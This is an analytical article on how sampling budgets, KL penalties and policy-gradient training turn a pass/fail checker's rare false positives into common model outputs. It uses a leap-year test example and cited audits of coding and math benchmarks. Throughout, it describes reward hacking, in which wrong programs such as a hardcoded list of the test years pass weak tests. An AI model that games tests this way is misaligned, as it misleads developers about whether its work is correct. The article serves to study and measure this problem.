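# How Sampling and KL Budgets Turn a Checker's Rare Errors into Common Model Behaviour

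## Pass/fail checkers, the outputs they wrongly accept, and three ways to optimize against them

A pass/fail checker is a program or model that marks a language model's output 1 for pass or 0 for fail. For code, the checker is usually a test suite. For mathematics, it is often an answer matcher, which compares the final answer with a key. A second language model can judge almost anything if someone sets a threshold for passing. Research papers mostly call all of these "verifiers". Developers use them to filter a finished model's outputs and to supply the reward during training. The second use is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that it now underpins most open reasoning models.

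A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this to people writing checks for conditions that any correct answer must meet, because those are easier to write down than correctness itself. An output that breaks one of these conditions is wrong, but an output that meets them all may still be wrong in a way nobody thought to test for.

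### A leap-year function with three tests

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks, each with a short description and three test cases. The running example is an invented task in the same format, in which the model must write a function `is_leap(year)` that returns True for leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a century year counts only if it is divisible by 400. The tests require False for 2023, True for 2024 and True for 2000. None of them uses a year like 1900, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year.

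A program that excludes every century year fails the tests because it returns False for 2000. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes because it is right for all three test years, though it is wrong for 1900. A program that returns True for every even year also passes, as does one that looks the year up in a list containing only 2000 and 2024. The two-entry list is plausible because MBPP prompts show the tests to the model. The checker gives these three wrong programs a score of 1, the same as a correct program.

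The blind spot is the set of all wrong outputs that the checker accepts. It depends on the task and the tests and not on any model. How often a model lands in it is a separate matter. Call the model's output distribution before any optimization the base policy, π0. Then, for one prompt:

- b, the blind-spot mass, is the probability that one sample from π0 is wrong and accepted;
- a, the correctly accepted mass, is the probability that one sample is correct and accepted;
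- s = a + b is the pass rate.

The checker's true positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. If the model is correct with probability p, then a is the true positive rate times p, and b is the false positive rate times (1 − p).

### The same tests, different models

The value of b depends on the model as well as the checker, because it contains 1 − p. The false positive rate also depends on the model, since different models make different mistakes. In an example with invented counts, three models each write 1,000 programs for the leap-year task, and the tests accept every correct one.

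| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 10 | 500 | 960 |
| Wrong and accepted | 3 | 50 | 12 |
| Wrong and rejected | 987 | 450 | 28 |
| b | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| s | 0.013 | 0.550 | 0.972 |
| False positive rate | 0.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong share of passes, b/s | 23% | 9% | 1.2% |

The weak model mostly writes code that does not run, so few of its errors pass the checker. The middling model often gets only half the rule right and writes the divide-by-4 program. The strong model makes few errors, but they tend to be subtle. From left to right, the false positive rate rises, the wrong share of passes falls, and b rises and then falls.

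Real measurements show the same divergence, but they can be confusing because papers use "false positive rate" for two of these rows. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger test suites. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among their passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the samples that study released to calculate instead the share of wrong programs that passed. On the HumanEval benchmark, this rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible, as the table shows.

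Language-model judges follow the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions without an answer key. It accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument, which is harder for a judge to spot than the contradictions in weak models' solutions. Checkers that give a score, unlike test suites, have a cut-off that can be reset, and its placement explains part of the problem. When Iyengar reset the cut-offs of 19 reward models so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the stronger generator's errors no longer passed more often.

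In practice, the size of the blind spots depends on the checker. Answer matchers err mainly by rejecting good answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based matcher that wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Test suites err mainly by accepting incorrect code. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the mean false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of 257 problems they also failed some solutions previously verified as correct. Even well-used suites can miss bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 confirmed cases of accepted but buggy code among 20,375 submissions that a single agent audited.

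Such figures need some care because they are usually measured against another checker, which can also be wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that 15.3% of the base-model programs that passed MBPP's roughly three tests per task failed an extended suite of about 105. This percentage estimates b/s. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward in one model's training runs but failed the extended suite, and only 48% had a genuine bug. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extended suite, such as tests that reject correct code or inputs that the task does not allow.

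### Random and systematic errors

Two checkers with equal false positive rates can differ in whether the same wrong output passes twice. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it doesn't depend on the prompt or the output beyond whether the output is correct. A test machine that gives every failing program a 1% chance of a "pass", whatever the program contains, makes random errors. A systematic error depends on some property of the output, such as a keyword or closeness to the right answer, so it recurs whenever that property does. The leap-year tests make a systematic error, since they pass the divide-by-4 program every time it is submitted.

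When the checker's errors are random, every wrong output has the same chance of being accepted, so a model has nothing to learn from them. There is no fixed blind spot, though b is still well defined as a probability. Systematic errors let a model learn which wrong programs pass, and in controlled training runs Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives did much more harm than random ones.

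Much of the error in language-model judges is systematic, although a judge may also change its verdict when given the same answer again. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and polling more judges does not average out these shared errors.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer tries to increase, here the checker's 0 or 1. The gold reward represents what people really want, here 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over a model's outputs, the proxy reward is the pass rate s, and the gold reward is the probability that an output is correct, which equals a if the checker accepts every correct program.

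*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sorts outputs into correct (probability a), wrongly accepted (probability b) and rejected, and points out that expected reward depends only on a + b. Suppose the middling model changes from a = 0.50 and b = 0.05 to a = 0.45 and b = 0.50. Its proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95 while its gold reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45. This would look like a success on the training dashboard. It is usually called reward hacking, although it need not involve any intent to cheat.

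### Three ways to push the pass rate up

Best-of-n sampling draws n samples from the base policy, π0, and keeps the one that the checker or scorer prefers. A pass/fail checker often produces ties. The simplest rule for breaking them picks at random among the samples that pass and returns nothing if none do. A common variant keeps drawing until a sample passes. The amount of optimization is the number of samples. Sampling does not change the model, so the next request starts again from π0, with the same a and b.

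KL-regularized training changes the model but charges for the distance it moves. The aim is a new policy π with a high average reward that stays close to π0, and the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is the sum over all outputs y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y)), in other words the average log-ratio of new to old probability, with the average taken under the new policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the base policy answers the leap-year task half the time with a one-line return statement and half the time with a chain of if-statements. Training moves it to 90% one-liners and 10% chains, and changes nothing within either style. The divergence is

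0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and going from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.511 nats. A developer can set a KL budget, which caps the divergence, or a KL penalty β, which subtracts β from the reward for every nat. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the shift to one-liners is 0.037, so the shift increases the net reward only if it raises the pass rate by more than 3.7 percentage points.

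Policy-gradient training makes many small updates to the policy. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used with pass/fail rewards to train its reasoning model R1. At each step, the current policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt and the checker scores them. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight with two passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. The even-year program gets the same +1.73 if it is one of the passes. If all the outputs pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. The amount of optimization is naturally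 counted in training steps, and after the first step, outputs are sampled from the updated policy instead of π0. Developers can add a KL penalty, but many leave it out. Zhang's runs, for instance, took 400 steps with groups of eight and no KL term.

### One error in 10,000

Suppose an even stronger model writes the two-entry list once in 10,000 samples and makes no other error that the tests accept, so b = 0.0001. Someone who reads a few hundred of its programs will probably never see the list, and it won't show up in an accuracy figure rounded to a tenth of a percent.

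Whether the list becomes frequent depends on whether "frequent" refers to finding it or selecting it. The list is found if it appears at least once among the samples, which will happen with enough draws even if the model doesn't change. It is selected if somebody ends up using it. About ten of 100,000 samples should be copies of the list, but if nearly all the other programs are correct and also pass, a random choice among the passing programs will rarely pick one. Correct answers can also be found without being selected. Iyengar shows that with enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces a right answer at least once on 98% of a set of mathematics problems, while a majority vote over its samples picks the right answer on only about 43%.

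A model produces the list habitually if a single fresh draw, with no filter, yields it much of the time. To reach that point, the model's own probability of producing the list has to rise from 0.0001 to, say, 0.5, a factor of 5,000. The checker gives the list the same score as a correct program, so it is not obvious what would cause such an increase, or how many samples, nats or training steps it would take.

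## Sampling until something passes: how many draws find a wrongly accepted output

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest kind of optimization to work out, because the model stays as it was. On a given prompt, each draw lands in the blind spot with probability b and misses it with probability 1 − b. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − b)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong and accepted is

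1 − (1 − b)^n.

For small b, (1 − b)^n is close to e^(−bn). Setting this to 0.5 gives n ≈ 0.69/b, and setting it to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/b.

| b | Chance of at least one in 100 draws | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 63% | 69 | 299 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 693,147 | 2,995,731 |

The same arithmetic limits what an audit can rule out. If an auditor reads 300 sampled programs, a model with b = 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no wrong program that passed. Ruling out b = 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 programs, and the auditor has to judge correctly whether each one works. Sampling requires only the checker's verdict, so 30,000 draws take far less work.

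### An even choice among the passes

A wrong program among the samples does no harm unless someone uses it. Suppose the selector picks evenly among the samples that pass and returns nothing if none do. Iyengar gives the exact chance of a correct result, with a short proof. Give every sample a random arrival time u between 0 and 1. Picking evenly among the passing samples is the same as picking the one that arrives earliest, because the order of arrival has nothing to do with the verdicts. A particular sample gives a correct result if it is correct and accepted, which has probability a, and if no other sample both passes and arrives before it. Each of the other n − 1 samples does that with probability su. Averaging over u and adding up the n samples gives

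P(correct) = ∫₀¹ n·a·(1 − su)^(n−1) du = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

Putting b in place of a gives

P(wrong) = (b/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^n is the chance that anything passes at all, and it is the only part that depends on n. The ratio of wrong to correct results is always b to a. The chance of a correct result can therefore never exceed a/s, the precision ceiling, and the wrong share of what the selector returns is b/s from the first sample onwards. The weak model in the leap-year example has a = 0.010 and b = 0.003:

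| Samples | Correct | Wrong | Nothing passes | Correct, if the tests rejected every wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 2.8% | 87.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 56.1% | 16.8% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 76.9% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With more draws, wrong programs go from 0.3% of requests to 23.1% because the selector returns a program more often. Their share of the returned programs is 23.1% in every row. Choosing evenly among passing programs can multiply the frequency of wrong results by at most 1/s, which is 77 for this model and 1.03 for the strong one, whose programs nearly all pass anyway. Filtering therefore makes a rare error common only where passes are rare. If the model never solves the problem, a = 0 and everything the selector returns is wrong.

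Up to ten samples, the faulty tests do almost as well as tests that reject every wrong program. Iyengar bounds the gap by running both checkers on the same samples, with the same arrival times and the same verdicts on correct outputs. Their results can differ only if the faulty checker accepts at least one wrong sample. If each sample has probability b of being wrong and accepted, the chance of this happening in n samples is at most nb, which is no larger than n times the false positive rate. For the weak model at ten samples, the bound is 3 percentage points and the actual gap is 0.13 points. At 1,000 samples, the actual gap is 23 points. Someone who tried these tests with ten samples per request would have little reason to suspect them.

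A selector that keeps drawing until something passes reaches the precision ceiling immediately and pays for it in samples. It needs 1/s draws on average, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show. It follows from their result that, if p is the model's accuracy without a checker, filtering adds

p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s,

where TPR and FPR are the checker's true and false positive rates. For the middling model this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9/0.55 ≈ 0.41, which takes it from 50% to 91%. A checker that accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones adds nothing.

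If each passing sample is equally likely to be chosen, drawing again after the first pass doesn't help. In Iyengar's simulations on contest programming problems, stopping at the first pass matched the success of a fixed plan and used 5–25% less of the budget. Filtering can reduce the number of problems solved when there is no second attempt. When Iyengar had a language model check single patches that a coding agent wrote for real software issues, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the checker rejected correct patches.

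In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the checker's strength on 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B solves sometimes, but in fewer than 70% of tries. They built test sets to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's wrong programs, and also tried the full official tests and a checker that accepts everything. Larger sample budgets helped mainly when the tests were strong enough to reject wrong programs. This fits the formula, because a checker that accepts everything has s = 1, which makes the chance of a correct result p for every n. The number of tests was a poor guide to strength, since the sets that rejected 25% of wrong programs averaged 1.3 tests per problem and those that rejected 75% averaged 1.5.

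### Taking the highest score

Many systems use more than a pass or fail verdict to choose an output. They return the output that a reward model scores highest, or they break ties among passing programs by speed or length, which can change the result completely.

Suppose the model that writes the two-entry list once in 10,000 samples writes correct, accepted programs 97% of the time. If the selector chooses uniformly at random among the passing programs, it returns the list about once in 9,700 requests, whether it draws a hundred samples or a million. Now suppose the model and tests stay the same, but the selector returns the shortest passing program. If the list is shorter than the correct programs, the selector returns it whenever it is sampled. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − b)^n, where b is the probability of the list in each sample and n is the number of samples. It is 1% at 100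 samples, 50% at 6,932 and 95% at 29,956, and it tends to 1 as n grows.

As n grows, the highest-scoring of n samples generally comes from higher in the range of scores. Iyengar proves that if there are finitely many score levels, accuracy approaches the share of top-level outputs that are correct, regardless of what happens at lower levels. Results with few samples can therefore be misleading. In an invented example, a judge marks answers out of 10. Of the samples, 30% get a 9, and all of these are correct. Another 0.2% get a 10, but three-quarters of these are wrong. The rest are wrong and get lower marks. Accuracy is 30% with one sample, 96% with ten, 86% with 100 and 35% with 1,000, and it keeps falling towards 25% as n grows.

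Whether picking the highest-scoring answer works better than picking at random among the answers that pass depends on how often the top-scoring answers are wrong. Iyengar selected answers using a score from Weaver, which combines many weak checkers. On the math problems in MATH-500, the selected answer was correct 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when judges passed or failed the answers. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the answer with the top Weaver score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge call per answer.

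### Why the strictest cut-off sets the limit

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of top-score selection on one prompt depends on only two things, the model's own accuracy p and the scorer's ROC curve. To draw the curve, start with the strictest cut-off and lower it gradually. At each cut-off, plot the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F. Strict cut-offs give points near the left edge, where the scorer accepts almost no wrong outputs. If scores are continuous, the accuracy of best-of-n is

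1 − (1 − p)·n·∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(n−1) dF.

The part after the first minus sign is the chance that the winner is wrong. Each of the n samples is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong sample's position among wrong outputs, ranked from the top, is equally likely to be anywhere from F = 0 to F = 1. The square bracket is the chance that another sample scores lower, and all n − 1 others have to. The whole curve matters with two samples, but with 1,000 the bracket is raised to the power of 999 and contributes almost nothing unless it is above about 0.995, so only the top half-percent or so of scores has much influence.

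In the limit, only the slope of the curve at F = 0 is left. Call this slope m. It measures how many times likelier a correct output is than a wrong one to get a top score. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy tends to

mp/(mp + 1 − p).

For a model that is right half the time, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 90% and a slope of 1 gives 50%, no better than a single sample. If blind-spot outputs take all the top scores, the slope and the limit are both 0. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy tends to 1. For a pass/fail checker, the curve is a straight line from the origin to a single point, so the slope is TPR/FPR and the limit is again a/s.

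Measurements with small n give little information about this slope. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any scorer whose accuracy tends to less than 1 and any number of samples already tried, two other scorers match its results up to that number as closely as desired, but the accuracy of one tends to 0 and that of the other to 1. For example, moving a slice of outputs with a total probability of one in a million to the top of the ranking changes the accuracy at 100 samples by at most 0.01 percentage points, because the slice almost never turns up. With enough samples, an output from the slice is almost certain to turn up and win, so the accuracy tends to 0 if the slice contains only wrong outputs and to 1 if it contains only correct ones.

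If a higher score always means better odds of being correct, the ROC curve is concave and accuracy never falls as n grows. But at small n, accuracy that will plateau can still look the same as accuracy that will eventually become perfect.

Dorner and colleagues saw scorers diverge in this way in practice. They drew 1,000 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to one grade-school mathematics question and had several language models score them. Best-of-n accuracy was almost the same for every scorer with up to three samples, then diverged. Over the full set of questions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as scorers with few samples, but their results differed as the number grew.

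Labelled samples make forecasting easier for a pass/fail checker, because its long-run behaviour on a prompt depends on two numbers, a and b, that can be estimated. Iyengar compared forecasts made from 32 labelled samples per problem for budgets up to 8,192. With a simulated checker, forecasts that extended the early trend as a power law were off by 7.6 points on average, while the exact formula with estimated error rates was off by 1.9. The formula's advantage was much smaller with real tests. For top-score selection on software issues, the power law did better than the formula, whose forecast depended heavily on the few highest scores. Neither method can account for an error too rare to appear in the labelled samples.

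### Checking the same output again

Running the checker several times and taking the majority verdict works well against random errors. For the test machine that passes failing programs 1% of the time, a majority of three runs cuts the rate to 0.03%. But the leap-year tests accept the two-entry list on every run, so repeating them changes nothing.

Language-model judges fall between these cases. Iyengar gives each output its own probability q of passing a single call. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts nearly every output with q above one half and rejects nearly every output with q below it. Write F₁ and T₁ for the false and true positive rates with one call, and Fₖ and Tₖ for those with a majority of k calls. The extra calls lower the precision ceiling exactly when

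Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when they raise the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

A higher false positive rate does not always lower the ceiling, as two of Iyengar's examples show. In both, the model is correct 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% pass each call to the judge with probability 0.75 and the rest with probability 0.05, so repeated calls push the false positive rate from 47% towards 60%. In the first example, the judge always accepts nine-tenths of the correct answers and never accepts the others, so the true positive rate stays at 90% and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, every correct answer passes each call with probability 0.6, so repeated calls push the true positive rate from 60% towards 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

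Iyengar also measured this with eight real judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance rose by a larger factor for wrong answers, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. But the average ceiling hardly moved, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples, raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

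Using several different judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges under a standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k judges with average correlation ρ. Ten smaller open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5.

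A unanimous panel can still be wrong fairly often, because requiring unanimity does not remove errors that all the judges share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible.

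### Realistic values for the formulas

Published audits mostly report b/s, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, pooled over many prompts. Several of them use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for the fixes. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote new tests for every patch that had passed, and these tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8%. The 19.8% figure may be too high, because some of the new tests may reject valid patches. A later audit, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), notes that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks at first required behaviour specific to the reference patch, though the developers revised or removed those tests before the count.

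Contest problems often have much stronger tests, because their writers try to catch wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes submitting 216 passing fixes to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which rejected four. The paper calls this 1.85% a false positive rate, but it is again a share of passes, here the share that the judge rejected.

Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which an attacker, allowed repeated attempts, found wrong patches that passed for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The blind spot is therefore not empty on those tasks, but this figure does not give b, which could be tiny for a model that isn't looking for such patches.

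Gupta and Joshi report a false positive rate in the strict sense for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in calibration data and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If those rates held, the precision ceiling would be 97% on a prompt that a model gets right half the time and 23% on one that it gets right once in a hundred tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from human checks: the more attempts a problem took before anything passed, the larger the share of passes that were wrong.

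## Prompts of unequal difficulty: why wrong outputs take a growing share of passes

On a single prompt, the share of the selector's returned outputs that are wrong is b/s, however many samples it draws. Across a whole benchmark, that share usually grows with n because prompts differ in difficulty. Easy prompts yield a pass within a few draws, so further draws add results mainly on hard prompts, where a pass is more likely to be wrong.

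In an invented set of prompts, half are easy, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.001, and half are hard, with a = 0.0001 and the same b. Because the selector chooses evenly among the passes, wrong outputs make up 0.2% of its selections on each easy prompt and 91% on each hard one.

| Samples per prompt | Easy prompts with a pass | Hard prompts with a pass | Correct results, all prompts | Wrong results, all prompts | Wrong share of results |
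|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 0.1% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 49.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 10.4% | 50.4% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 30.4% | 36.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Nearly every easy prompt has an output that passes within ten draws. Raising the number of draws from 10 to 1,000 adds 3 percentage points of correct results and 30 points of wrong ones.

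If the checker accepts every correct output, its false positive rate is lower on the hard prompts (0.1%) than on the easy ones (0.2%). Wrong outputs still make up a larger share of passes on the hard prompts because a is 5,000 times smaller there.

The wrong share grows only when each prompt counts once. If an auditor pooled every passing sample, the easy prompts would supply about 455 times as many passes as the hard ones at any n, so the wrong share would stay at 0.4% even when almost half of the prompts have wrong results.

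### Where the late passes come from

Suppose the selector stops at the first pass, which gives the same odds as an even choice among all the passes. A prompt yields its first pass at draw k with probability s(1 − s)^(k−1), and that pass is wrong with probability b/s. Among the first passes that arrive at draw k, the wrong share is therefore

E[b(1 − s)^(k−1)] / E[s(1 − s)^(k−1)],

where E is the average over prompts. For a given k, the term s(1 − s)^(k−1) is largest at s = 1/k. A first pass at draw 2 is thus most likely on a prompt with a pass rate near one half, and a first pass at draw 1,000 on a prompt with a pass rate near 0.001, if the set contains such prompts.

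In the example, the share of first passes that are wrong rises from 0.4% at draw 1 to 48% at draw 10 and 91% at draw 20. This rise is hard to see in the running total, because only 1.2% of all first passes from the first ten draws are wrong.

The effect occurs whenever a falls faster than b as prompts get harder, even if b varies between prompts. If b is zero on the hard prompts, extra draws do no harm, because those prompts either get a correct answer or stay unanswered. Iyengar found that the public tests for most problems in CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, accepted no wrong programs, though the tests for a few accepted many. A checker can also be stricter on harder problems, which slows the rise in the share of passes that are wrong. In Iyengar's data on software issues, a language model that judged patches was more lenient on the easy issues.

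### Checking the passes by hand and with better tests

In an early systematic measurement of this rise, Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model and ran the ones that passed against the larger test suite. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Task difficulty was strongly bimodal. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong passes were more likely on the hard tasks that remained.

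The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. The two-difficulty arithmetic may explain it, though the study did not test this. The mix of tasks behind the passes changes abruptly after a few draws if a model finds most tasks either very easy or very hard, and more slowly if difficulty is more evenly spread.

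Wrong programs made up a larger share of weaker models' passes. For some of these models, accuracy among passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single sample, so they could not match GPT-4o with any number of draws. Much of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passes were correct. The hardest tasks also have the least data. Even with 1,000 samples per task, the weak model Command Light produced no passes on a substantial fraction of tasks, so the wrong share on those tasks could be anything from 0 to 100%.

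*Mining or Synthesis?* sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts Qwen3-8B needed to get a pass. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and an answer matcher checked them. The first group of problems had one pass and one fail in the first two attempts. The second had no pass in the first two but at least one in the next two, and the third had none in the first four but at least one in the next four. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then graded 100 passes from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each.

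| Share of passes graded wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance. The model judges found the same trend but far fewer errors, in one case about a quarter as many as the people did. Someone who relied on the model judges would see that later passes are worse but would badly underestimate how many are wrong.

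The first group leaves out problems on which both attempts passed, so 28% is not the rate for easy problems in general. Under the model judges' instructions, a solution with faulty reasoning is wrong even if its final answer is right. Most of the wrong solutions here are probably of this kind, because answer matchers rarely accept a wrong final answer. Such a solution does no harm to a user who needs only the answer, but it matters more to someone who wants a proof or good training data.

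The figures also show a and b both falling. The paper's simplified analysis assigns a pass rate of 1/N to a problem that first passes at attempt N. With rates of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for the three groups, a falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and then 0.06, while b falls from about 0.14 to 0.09 and then 0.06. The paper's proof that later passes are worse assumes a constant false positive rate, but on this rough estimate the rate falls from 22% to 7%. Wrong outputs are apparently less likely to pass by luck on harder problems. If the false positive rate had stayed at 22%, about 84% of the passes in the middle group would have been wrong, not 35%.

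Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step and also found more flawed passes on harder benchmarks. For this test, a reward model chose among 256 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. When they varied the number of samples, a gap between automatic and human-checked accuracy remained at every number they tried. The share of passes that were flawed was even higher when they counted a problem as solved if any of its samples passed. Weaker models did not always have a higher share, however. On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the small specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

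### When to stop drawing

If wrong results are costly, there may be a point at which returning nothing is better than drawing again. Suppose a correct result earns 1, a wrong one costs c, no result earns 0, and samples are free. On a single prompt with known a and b, the choice is all or nothing: keep drawing until something passes if a > cb, and otherwise don't start. A finite limit makes sense only when nobody knows how hard the prompt is. Each failed draw is then evidence that the prompt is hard. Another draw is worthwhile as long as a first pass on that draw would be wrong with probability below

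1/(1 + c).

At c = 4, this threshold is 20%. In the two-difficulty example, the wrong share of first passes is 11% at draw 7 and just over 20% at draw 8, so the best limit is seven draws. That limit gives an average payoff of 0.48 per prompt. A limit of 1,000 draws gives −0.69, even though more prompts end up with a correct result.

Stroebl and colleagues computed this payoff by replaying their HumanEval samples in 1,000 random orders. At c = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. For models whose wrong share rises slowly, the best limit was much higher, especially when c was low. When c was high enough, the best limit was zero. The best limit is sensitive to c, and they do not say which value fits any real use.

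In their theoretical model, one or two failures are strong evidence that a task is hard. With values estimated from Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. One attempt that fails the tests lowers the probability that the task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. A third attempt is then more likely to be a wrong program that passes (21%) than a correct one (15%). If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

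A related problem is how to share a fixed number of draws among many prompts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among prompts and found at least 13 that give the hardest prompts the most attempts. This works well if the model can solve most of the prompts within the budget. Otherwise, this approach uses draws on prompts that the model has almost no chance of solving, and if the checker is faulty, passes on those prompts are the most likely to be wrong.

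Bae tested the opposite approach, using a related model's past results to decide which unsolved problem to try next. With a perfect checker and an average of 16 attempts per problem, this method solved 27% of problems on the hardest workload, compared with 14% when taking the unsolved problems in turn. The gain shrank by about 40% when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%. At 5%, a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of a wrong pass within 16 attempts. Wrong passes then remove most of these problems from the queue under either method, so identifying them in advance saves few attempts. Rejecting 20% of correct answers hardly reduced the gain, because the model could try again.

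### How many hard prompts there are

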